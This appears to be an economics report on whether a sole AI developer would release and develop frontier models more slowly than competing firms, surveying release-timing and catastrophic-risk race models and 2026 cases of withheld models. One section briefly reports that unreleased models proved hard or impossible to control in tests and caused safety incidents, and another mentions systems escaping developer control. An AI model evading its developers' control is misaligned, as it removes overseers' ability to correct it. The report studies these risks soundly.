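The study's demand model treats the early 2026 market as three developers with 27 percent each, with the remaining 19 percent going to other options such as free versions and small open-weight models. In the model, a new version takes sales from all other products in proportion to their shares. Of every 100 sales it wins, about 27 come from the developer's own older versions, 54 from its two rivals and 19 from the other options, so the developer gains about 73 sales overall. If one company owned all three product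 lines, 81 of the 100 sales would come from its own existing products, and it would gain only 19.

The formulas for developers that stop releasing models give the same ratio. A developer that stopped while the others continued would lose market share at a rate of about 87 percent a year. If all three stopped together, each would lose share to the other options at a rate of about 41 percent a year. By this measure, removing the rivals would remove a little over half of the pressure to release.

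These calculations hold prices fixed and count only market share. They understate what a sole developer would gain from a better version, because it could also charge more for that version or sell more of it to existing customers. The data also cover the customers who switch most easily, and leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a developer's own app. Having rivals matters less when customers are slow to leave.

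The replacement effect doesn't stop developers from releasing models that take sales from their own products when rivals are close. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor. Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, so many of those customers might have left anyway.

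### The release game

Zhang and colleagues also built a model of when developers release their improvements. Two identical developers sell one AI model each, and open-weight models compete with both. The research frontier advances at a steady pace that neither developer affects. Each month, a developer can pay a fixed cost to bring its product up to the frontier, or wait and let it fall another month behind. Because every release has this cost, developers release several months of improvements at once.

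Suppose two developers' products are both three months behind the frontier. By the study's formulas, each developer has 36 percent of the market and open-weight models have the other 28 percent. If only one developer releases a new model, its share rises to 54 percent, with 10 of the 18 points coming from its rival and 8 from open-weight models. If the release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, the extra profit covers that in about three weeks. A cartel that owned both products would gain only the 8 points from open-weight models, so it would need about seven weeks to cover the same cost.

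The cartel is a benchmark that maximizes the developers' joint profit, and the planner also counts customers' benefits. The table's last column applies the same formulas to a case the study doesn't report, a sole developer with a single product. All figures are releases per product per year.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Two competing developers | Joint-profit cartel | Planner | Sole developer with one product |
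|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 | 2 |

The cartel releases less often than the competing developers at every cost, as the theory of business stealing predicts, but it waits only roughly a month longer between releases. At the lowest cost, the competing developers release every two months and the cartel every three. At the highest cost, the intervals are about ten and eleven months. A one-month difference is close to the smallest possible in a model with monthly decisions.

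The cartel also keeps two products and pays to update both. A sole developer could put all its resources into one product, and under these formulas would update it at least as often as either competitor updates its own. Customers would still see fewer new models. At a cost of 0.4 percent, the competing developers take turns, so one of them releases a model every month, while the sole developer releases one every two months.

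The cartel and the sole developer release new models only because they face open-weight competitors. Without that competition, each would have the whole market however old its products were, so it would never pay for a release. This result is extreme because the game fixes total spending and prices, as does the two-firm model behind the inverted U. We therefore can't use the game to predict how a fully secure monopolist would behave. The small differences in the table apply only to developers that face open-weight competitors whose models improve as fast as the frontier.

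An even larger limitation is that the game holds the pace of research fixed. It compares how soon developers release what they could already sell, but a merger might also change how fast they make discoveries. If a sole developer took two years to reach a capability that competitors would have reached in one, an extra month before release would hardly matter.

The game also fixes the cost of a release, so it leaves out the choice developers often have to release sooner by testing less. The real cost is uncertain, and Zhang and colleagues put it between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the frontier developers' combined revenue. For costs between 1 and 3 percent, the game has no stable solution of the kind they look for, because each developer would keep changing its plans in response to the other's. At costs of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, the competing developers release four to six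 times a year, about as often as the leading developers in the data.

The planner releases most often because customers gain more from an improved model than rivals lose. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with standard pricing, the profit a developer takes from its rivals is about three quarters of the benefit that customers get without paying for it. They conclude that developers invest too little in better models. But they count only profits and customers' benefits, so the planner's release pace is a poor guide for models that could cause a catastrophe.

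### How close the open-weight models are

Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations, or from about nine months to four and a half at the frontier's measured rate of progress. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also describes a shrinking gap. It cites evidence that the split between open and closed models in one marketplace changes with their relative prices and capabilities, as we would expect if they compete for the same customers.

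Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that a narrowing of this size would raise the share of the other options from 19 to 39 percent. The leading developers would then lose share at about 66 percent a year, instead of 41 percent, if they all stopped releasing models. So competition among the leading developers makes less difference as open-weight models get closer to theirs.

However, the formulas match the data only loosely. The measured share of the other options fell from 27 to 15 percent after May 2025, even though the gap was narrowing. These options are free versions and small or untested models, while the study counts many of the best-known open-weight models as ordinary competitors. The 19 percent figure therefore understates the open-weight competition that a company would face if it merged all the closed developers.

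A sole developer would also find it hard to avoid competition by buying its challengers. According to *State of AI* (2026), which analyses use on the same marketplace, new open-weight models often reach large-scale use within weeks, and by late 2025 no single model accounted for more than a quarter of open-model use. A drug company may need to buy only one promising challenger, but an AI developer would have to buy several, and anyone who had downloaded their models could keep running them after the purchase.

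Demand for closed models can grow even as competition from open-weight models increases. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use) to 58 trillion between January 2025 and July 2026. Open models gained share during that period, but use of closed models also grew. Some of the reward for releasing a new model evidently comes from new customers and new uses, and a sole developer would receive that part too.

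### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's LaMDA is the closest example in AI of an established firm holding back a new product. Google already had this conversational system when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but had not opened it to the public as a rival product. Google dominated web search and had faced no comparable chatbot until then.

At a company meeting in December, employees asked about Google's lack of a released competitor to ChatGPT. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that they also said Google had similar capabilities. If so, Google had already developed the technology but delayed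 its release.

Google's explanation for its caution in releasing a chatbot is plausible. Gizmodo describes the worry that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products, a risk that a start-up with little to lose doesn't face. Slashdot quotes Google's Jeff Dean as saying that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". A company with other valuable products can have this reason for caution whether or not it has competitors.

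The replacement effect is a second explanation, one that executives had less reason to mention. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst on the fear that language models would take market share from Google and disrupt its position as people's entry point to the internet. Google's own chatbot could also have drawn people away from the search pages where the company sold advertising.

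After ChatGPT's success, Google set up a fast-track review process called "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Google now had more to lose by waiting, because withholding its LaMDA chatbot technology no longer kept chatbots away from people who used its search engine. Reputation alone can't explain the change, since Google still had its reputation to protect.

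ChatGPT may also have made releasing a chatbot look less risky to Google, because it showed that millions of people wanted one and would put up with its errors. This is the advantage of going second in some of the timing models, and it is a different mechanism from the fear of losing customers. Both mechanisms depended on another company releasing first, so Google would probably have waited longer if it had been the only company able to build a chatbot.

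### Releases in late 2026

Developers now release models far more often than in 2022. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol arrived, and Google previewed Gemini 4 Argon, within a few days in late September. By 18 November, Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

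Developers would also release models often if research were moving quickly and each release cost little, so a fast pace doesn't by itself show that competition is the cause. Some of these releases are also small advances. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, though it cost about 17 percent less per task and took about 40 percent less time. A sole developer might well offer a faster, cheaper version too, either to attract new customers or to save on chips.

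Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in most of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues studied. It released eight frontier versions between February 2024 and May 2026, and the typical one came out a week after a rival's. If rivals' 22 frontier releases had been randomly timed over that period, the typical gap would have been closer to four weeks. This suggests that Anthropic was responding to its rivals, or had models ready and held them until a rival released one. But eight releases are too few to rule out chance, and developers may also release models at similar times because they get access to new chips or methods at the same time.

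### Models that developers have held back

In 2025, safety concerns mostly changed how developers released models, rather than whether they did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, but still released them. In 2026, developers began to restrict who could use their strongest models, sometimes for months.

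In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic gave the model to a consortium that would use it to fix such flaws, and announced no plans for a commercial release. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this release with Anthropic's earlier view that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

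The delay was probably expensive, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances enough in twelve weeks to roughly halve the share a model can win at launch. That makes it hard to dismiss the safety reasons as a pretext, unless Anthropic also lacked the chips to serve more customers. Anthropic may have reversed course quickly because it finished the safeguards quickly, perhaps spurred by competition, or because it accepted weaker safeguards than it would have wanted without rivals. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

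Governments can also delay releases. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the administration's request. Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". This delay did not depend on the number of developers, and a government could have asked the same of a monopolist.

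Safety concerns and competition affected different parts of Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon. Google initially limited the model to vetted cybersecurity experts so that hackers could not misuse it, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, adds that these experts received it without the usual limits on cybersecurity work, and that businesses and consumers would get access later. Google would have reason to give defenders a head start even without rivals. Competition better explains why Google publicised the model's test scores before most customers could use it, because a customer who expects a strong Google model soon has less reason to switch to Anthropic or OpenAI.

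By November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

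So two close competitors were both holding back their best products, which would not be expected in a simple race to release. Each may find it easier to wait while the other is waiting, as in the models of firms that watch each other, but in those models both may also release as soon as one expects the other to. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

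The companies also lose less by delaying a release than a carmaker would by storing a finished car, because they can use an unreleased model themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A sole developer that delayed releases could still face these risks as early as competing developers do.

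## Models of one AI developer when release or development is dangerous

The game of releasing AI models leaves out the possibility that a model is dangerous. Suppose three AI companies are worth 300 each, and each has a finished model. Releasing it a month early would earn the company 10 from new customers but carry a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends the whole industry. The company's own expected loss is 6, which is 2 percent of 300, so it releases early and ignores its two competitors' combined expected loss of 12. An owner of all three companies would weigh an expected loss of 18 against the gain of 10 from each early release, so it would wait.

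This is the shared-hazard argument for expecting a sole developer to be slower. It works without business stealing, since the gain of 10 comes from new customers, but it requires each company's work to add a separate danger. If a sole developer could serve everyone with one model, it would gain 30 from an early release and risk only 18. It would then release as early as the three companies do, though the world would face one 2 percent risk instead of three.

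*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case. The catastrophe enters every developer's payoff, so it cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy, and a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race. Five models from 2026 cover less extreme cases, and each represents the sole developer differently.

### Releasing a product that may be unsafe

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company with a finished AI product that may be unsafe. The company can release it now, or test it for one period and release it in the next. A safe product earns a profit in each period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released, and the company pays for part of the damage. Tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones. Release shows with certainty whether the product is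 safe, and the company can then withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm.

Say a safe product earns 100 a period, a catastrophe costs the company 100, and the chance that the product is unsafe is 55 percent. If the company releases now, it has a 45 percent chance of earning 200 over two periods and a 55 percent chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 35. If tests catch 95 percent of unsafe products, it earns an average of 42 by waiting, because it gives up one period's profit but avoids nearly all the liability. A sole developer therefore waits, but it would release now if tests caught fewer than about 82 percent of unsafe products.

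The risk is this high only because the liability equals one period's profit. If the liability were 99 times as large, a company would face the same sort of choice at a risk of about 1 percent.

Now suppose two companies have such products. If one releases first, it keeps more than half the market after the other joins. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where any flaw in one company's product is also in the other's, as might happen if both used similar training methods.

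| Company's average profit if it | Tests catch 95%, first company keeps 80% of the market | Tests catch 88%, first company keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Releases now, as does the other | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Tests first, as does the other | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| Releases now while the other tests | 26.0 | 14.8 |
| Tests while the other releases now | 9.0 | 20.3 |

In the middle column, each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It is more likely when the first-mover advantage is larger and when the products are more similar. Similarity matters because a head start is worth most when the rival will also have a safe product to sell, which happens more often when the two products are alike.

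In the right-hand column, each company does better by testing, whatever the other does. If its rival releases, it can free-ride by learning from that release whether its own product is safe. Both companies therefore wait, although both would earn more if both released now, and competition is slower than the joint-profit benchmark.

The possible outcomes depend mainly on the risk. If the first company keeps 80 percent of the market, races can occur at risks between 50 and about 62 percent, and free-riding can occur between about 62 and 73 percent. At higher risks, no company releases early, with or without competition. In some cases, two outcomes are possible, and each company releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

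The free-riding result doesn't show that competitors would be slower than a sole developer. It compares competitors with two companies that agree on when to release but test separately and don't share the results. If both wait, an unsafe product stays off the market only if both tests catch the flaw. With the weaker tests, at least one company misses it 23 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a sole developer with one product. The sole developer would earn 38 by testing and 35 by releasing now, so it waits too.

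Under the same formulas, competitors would rarely wait when a sole developer would release. If companies share any flaw and care equally about both periods, this happens only when the first company keeps less than about 62 percent of the market and the risk falls within a band less than three percentage points wide. Because of free-riding, competition probably doesn't always speed up release, but that is a weak reason to expect a monopolist to be quicker.

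The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. This assumption fits a faulty chatbot better than a system that has escaped its developer's control. If withdrawal were impossible, a sole developer in this example would have no reason to release early, because it couldn't act on what it learned from the release.

### How far to push a dangerous technology

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two companies would develop AI if both felt this way.

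In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology, whether or not anyone releases it. Two companies improve their technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits grows as the leading technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning profits.

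A company should continue development as long as its profit would grow at a faster rate than its yearly risk of losing everything. If its profit would grow 40 percent a year, it continues when the risk is 30 percent a year but would rather stop when the risk is 50 percent.

In this model, a sole developer stops sooner than a competing company mainly because it can raise its profit only by improving its technology, whereas a competing company can also win customers from its rival (business stealing). The sole developer's larger profits don't by themselves make it more cautious under this rule, because they increase its potential gain and its potential loss in the same proportion.

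Fudenberg and Koh prove that competing companies never both stop development before a monopolist would. They represent the monopolist as a company whose rival never got beyond the starting point, and they assume that each improvement is worth at least as much to a company, in percentage terms, when its rival's technology is better. If one competitor stops first, at the same level of technology as the other or a lower one, the other therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist has. The two also wouldn't stop early at the same moment, because either would gain by letting the other stop and continuing alone.

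The model also gives an upper limit on the risk a company will accept. The most optimistic view a company can take of its own prospects is that its rival will never improve again. Above some level of risk, even a company that believes this would stop. At that point, a company that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

In one of the paper's examples, better technology raises a company's profit at 30 percent a year, and two evenly matched companies can each gain at a further 50 percent a year by pulling ahead. The risk starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year. The table gives the stopping points. The first row is for a company with no rival.

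| | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Company with no rival | 1.0 | 22% |
| Company whose rival never left the starting point | 1.9 | 44% |
| Two level companies, upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

The company with no rival stops when the risk reaches 30 percent a year, while the two evenly matched companies may continue until it reaches 80 percent. If market shares didn't depend on technology, the upper and lower limits would be the same and competition would make no difference.

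The model fixes the speed of development, however, so the sole developer moves exactly as fast as the competitors until it stops. The result is about how far companies go with a dangerous technology, not how quickly they take each step.

Competition does more harm when companies learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Unlike a sole developer, each company then wants its rival to stop first, because the first to stop falls behind until the other notices. If the delay is long enough, both may continue until the disaster happens. If it is short, they overshoot the upper limit by an amount comparable to the average delay.

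### Rivals that slow down without merging

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a company developing at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research. The companies can race at full speed or *pace* themselves, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

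Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and safety research moves at half that speed. If two equally advanced companies both develop at full speed, each one's profit grows by about 10 percent a year. If both slow to the speed of safety research, it grows by about 5 percent. Suppose also that being ahead of safety research carries the same risk each year, however far ahead the company is.

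- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, the companies race, and an agreement to pace themselves would not last.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10 percent, a company does better to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.

In the middle range, the threat of competition keeps both companies slow, because each expects the other to start racing if it doesn't hold back.

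Fudenberg and Koh don't compare these rivals with a monopolist, but their formulas also apply to one. With no rival to reduce its profit, a sole developer would gain 20 percent a year at full speed and 10 percent at the safe pace, so it would go at full speed at any risk below 10 percent. It would therefore be faster in the middle range than two competitors that pace themselves. The competitors gain less from racing because each one's progress cancels half of the other's.

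This depends on how a merger would affect profits. If the merged company's profit grew by only 10 percent a year at full speed, as it does for each of the two level rivals, it would slow down at any risk above 5 percent, making it at least as cautious as they are. Still, the example shows that a sole developer isn't necessarily slower, even when everyone understands the danger.

Pacing without a merger requires companies to see what their rivals are doing, because a company that secretly races builds up a lead before anyone responds. With a risk of 7 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent, the companies in this example can sustain pacing if new models stay hidden for no more than 4.7 years. At a risk of 5.5 percent, the limit falls to about one year. Because developers now keep their strongest models in-house, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could track and report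 internal progress.

### Dividing the same resources among more companies

A merger changes who owns the chips and employs the researchers, but not how many there are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closest to modelling this change. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it.

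In these models, when more companies share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. By the same logic, a single company with all the resources would be the slowest and the safest, since it has no rival to beat.

They also find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

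For example, suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of going well, in which case the winner gains 100, and a 40 percent chance of going badly, in which case every company loses 200. A sole developer would lose 20 on average by building it (60 - 80), so it would give up the project. One of three equal competitors has a one-third chance of winning, so it expects to lose 60 by staying in the race (20 - 80). If it drops out and the others continue, it expects to lose 80. It therefore stays, although all three would be better off if nobody built AGI.

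In this model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. According to the Harris School, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of those resources on safety. A well-funded sole developer could therefore be both faster and safer than a poorly funded one.

In Polborn (2025), *Competitively Irresponsible*, recklessness requires at least two competitors, but each additional one reduces it. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, in which more companies make the danger worse, so the difference comes from the assumptions of the two models. In both models, a sole developer is safer than two competitors.

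### Why the laboratories in Gan's model hurry

Gan's estimates of 18 months for three competing laboratories and 69 months under a common rule depend on an assumed scenario, and Gan fitted the strength of commercial competition to match that scenario. The model is more useful for comparing two causes of haste, the shared hazard and the race to be first.

Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research. Each extra month of delay reduces the danger by giving safety research more time. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their rewards later. A competing laboratory accepts the month only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points. The shared hazard accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, because each laboratory counts only a third of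 the danger it creates. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for a commercial prize that an early finisher is more likely to win.

| | Computing power used for research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three competing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
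| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The contest and the laboratories' disregard for part of the danger make each other worse, so removing either one slows the laboratories a great deal. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much risk for the same chance at the prize. The share of the extra catastrophe risk attributed to each cause therefore depends on which is removed first. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes about 65 percent to the contest, or 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

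To reach the 69 months, the laboratories have to cut research to 0.06 percent of their computing power. Halving research would only lengthen the 18 months to 22, because the laboratories keep adding chips. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would take 30 months and face a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

A common rule also differs from a monopoly because the three laboratories remain separate, each with its own chips, and one of them still wins the prize. For a single laboratory, Gan's formulas also give 69 months if its work is as dangerous as that of all three together, and 55 months if it is a third as dangerous. But a merged laboratory would have three times the computing power. If it used half of that for research, as the competing laboratories do, it could finish in about 12.5 months. It has no reason to do so under Gan's formulas, but a government that wanted to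 overtake another country might give it one.

Gan finds that laboratories could also reach the slow pace without a merger if they all published their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance the same shared technology, so each would take full account of the danger and slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories usually publish after a delay, which restores some of the competition.

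### Danger and the replacement effect

The models by Choi and colleagues and by Gan don't include Arrow's replacement effect, because their developers have no older product to protect. In these models, the sole developer, or the rule that stands in for one, is slower because it has no competitor to beat and bears the industry's whole loss. Both reasons would apply even to a new company with no sales.

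When a company does have existing profits, danger adds to Arrow's effect. In his market, the monopolist earns 400 from the old method. Suppose using a new method might cause a catastrophe that ends the industry. The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe at which the monopolist would still gain by using the new method.

| Unit cost falls from 60 to | Profit if all goes well | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
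|---|---|---|
| 59 | 420 | 5% |
| 40 | 900 | 56% |
| 10 | 2,025 | 80% |

A newcomer with nothing to lose would accept any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. The monopolist is more cautious, especially about small improvements, where Arrow's effect is also proportionally strongest. But it is cautious only to protect its own profits, so it would accept a 56 percent chance of catastrophe for the medium invention, no matter how many people outside the company might suffer.

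Choi and colleagues work out when a sole developer would release at the right time for society. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the company earns, the company should be liable for half the damage that an unsafe one causes. It releases too early if it is liable for less, but greater liability makes it too cautious because it pays for more of the harm and still doesn't count what customers gain. In practice, a company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability will fall far short of the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

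The 69 months in Gan's model have a similar limitation. That pace is best for the laboratories, which in the model care about their own rewards and survival and ignore customers' benefits and everyone else's losses. Even at that pace, the laboratories accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

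## Whether a sole AI developer would be the monopolist of the theory

The monopolist in Arrow's theory can't be displaced, already earns money from an old product, and cares only about profit. A single frontier AI project might differ in all three ways. Unlike a cement maker, it could also use its current product to develop the next one.

### Who would still compete with it

Most proposals for a single project are for a single Western project. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which 79 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. By this count, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for developers was about 490. If all the American developers had merged, it would have risen to roughly 2,000, still far below a monopoly's 10,000. The count exaggerates competition at the top, because it gives a minor model the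 same weight as the best one.

Usage figures also suggest that a Western project would have competitors. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, and American developers for 33 percent. These shares measure activity rather than revenue, and Anthropic earned the most on that marketplace in most of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues studied. But many customers there already use Chinese models, and could use them more if an American monopolist stopped improving its own.

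A Western project would therefore be a threatened monopolist, and how strongly it was motivated to preempt rivals would depend on its lead. In a 2024 note for Forethought on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that the United States would have less reason to race if it were further ahead of China. But they doubt that a merger in America would necessarily increase the lead, because it might prompt a merger in China and greater efforts to steal American models.

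Defenders of a single project can reply that governments could remove the threat by law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the US Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over the distribution of essential supplies. A government project might use it to take so much computing power that no one else in the country could train a frontier model. Whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

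Will MacAskill's 2026 plan for an international project, also published by Forethought, would extend the ban abroad. Member countries would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved them. The founders would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Countries that kept training frontier models without permission would lose access to AI-related trade. The project would be close to a secure monopolist if China joined. Otherwise, the project would still have a rival, though the restrictions might lengthen its lead over China.

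### Whether the market has room for only one

A sole developer might remain the only one even without a ban if AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two. A railway between two towns is a typical example, since a second line would cost about as much to build as the first and the two would have to share the passengers.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that AI faces a "growing force towards natural monopoly". Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little. Spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, so a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. They think this helps explain why small developers such as Inflection AI and Adept made deals with Microsoft and Amazon that resembled takeovers.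 But the market is growing too, and they don't know whether it will grow faster than the costs.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs are small compared with the market. GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They argue that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a railway's competitors would only have needed to wait a few years.

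These arguments largely concern different parts of the market. If spending at the frontier keeps tripling each year and the cost of matching a given model keeps halving every eight months, a company six months behind would spend about a third as much on training as the leader, and a company a year behind would spend about a ninth. A sole developer should therefore expect followers, even if nobody can afford to match it.

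The frontier probably has less room than Goldstein and Salib's comparison implies. Their figures leave out the experiments and salaries behind a training run, and the two attribute the frontier companies' losses largely to heavy spending on research and growth. If a company must keep spending that heavily to stay at the frontier, the spending is part of the cost of competing there.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a second project has an incentive to enter if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, since each project could cover its costs with half the revenue. This assumes that entry leaves total revenue unchanged. If training costs 10 and a sole seller takes in 25, two sellers that kept prices the same would take in 12.5 each. If competition cut the total to 16, each would take in 8 and lose 2. Such a drop is plausible, since Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024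 prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

User data seems unlikely to protect a leading AI developer the way it protects a social network. Goldstein and Salib point out that developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Korinek and Vipra also doubt that user data is the main source of improvement.

Korinek and Vipra are more worried about developers using AI to build AI. A company with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on its next model, and might get so far ahead that nobody could catch it. This could turn a threatened monopolist into a secure one, but only after it had done research faster than everyone else. Defenders of a single project could accept this early period of fast research, since they mainly want the project to be able to slow down once it has a lead.

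However, leads in AI have been fragile so far. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

### Whether it has an old business to protect

The replacement effect depends on what the project already sells, so it depends on how a government creates the project. Suppose existing AI models earn 100 a year, and a new one would earn 90, including 60 taken from the existing models. A project formed by merging today's companies would own those models and gain only 30. A new public laboratory with no customers would gain the full 90. The old companies couldn't respond if the law stopped them from training anything better.

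The new laboratory would have this stronger incentive only for its first model. Its second would take sales largely from the first, so the laboratory would soon have as much to protect as the merged project. A founder who wanted slow releases would therefore get them sooner by merging existing companies than by starting a new one.

MacAskill's plan falls in between. The project would own the new models but hire one or more existing companies to build them, and companies worth over $1 trillion could buy shares. Google, for instance, might own part of the project while still selling its older models. A release would then raise the value of its shares in the project but draw customers away from those older models. Companies would have no vote on when to release, but a contractor in the same position could still influence the pace of the work.

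Existing profits matter less if the new product is valuable enough. In a scenario that Goldstein and Salib sketch for 2045, four leading AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 is about a thousandth of what each would take in. It would make no commercial sense to hold back AGI to protect chatbot subscriptions. Someone who expects a monopolist to be slow can reply that AGI probably won't arrive in one step. If each version is only somewhat better than the last, a merged project will always have profits from the previous version to protect, however valuable the whole series turns out to be.

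### Aims other than profit

Neither Arrow's incentive nor Schumpeter's applies directly to a project that doesn't try to maximise profit. Such a project won't innovate more slowly to protect its existing profits, or faster to gain a monopoly.

How far this matters depends on the proposal. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) expects AGI to have mainly commercial uses, so its model is Intelsat, an international organisation set up to own a satellite network, rather than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to one or more corporations with shareholders around the world. If there were only one, the theory of monopoly would fit it fairly well.

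Today's companies aren't pure profit-maximisers either. Korinek and Vipra describe how OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with any further profit going to a non-profit. But OpenAI still needed enough revenue to pay for its computing power, as would a public project without a guaranteed budget.

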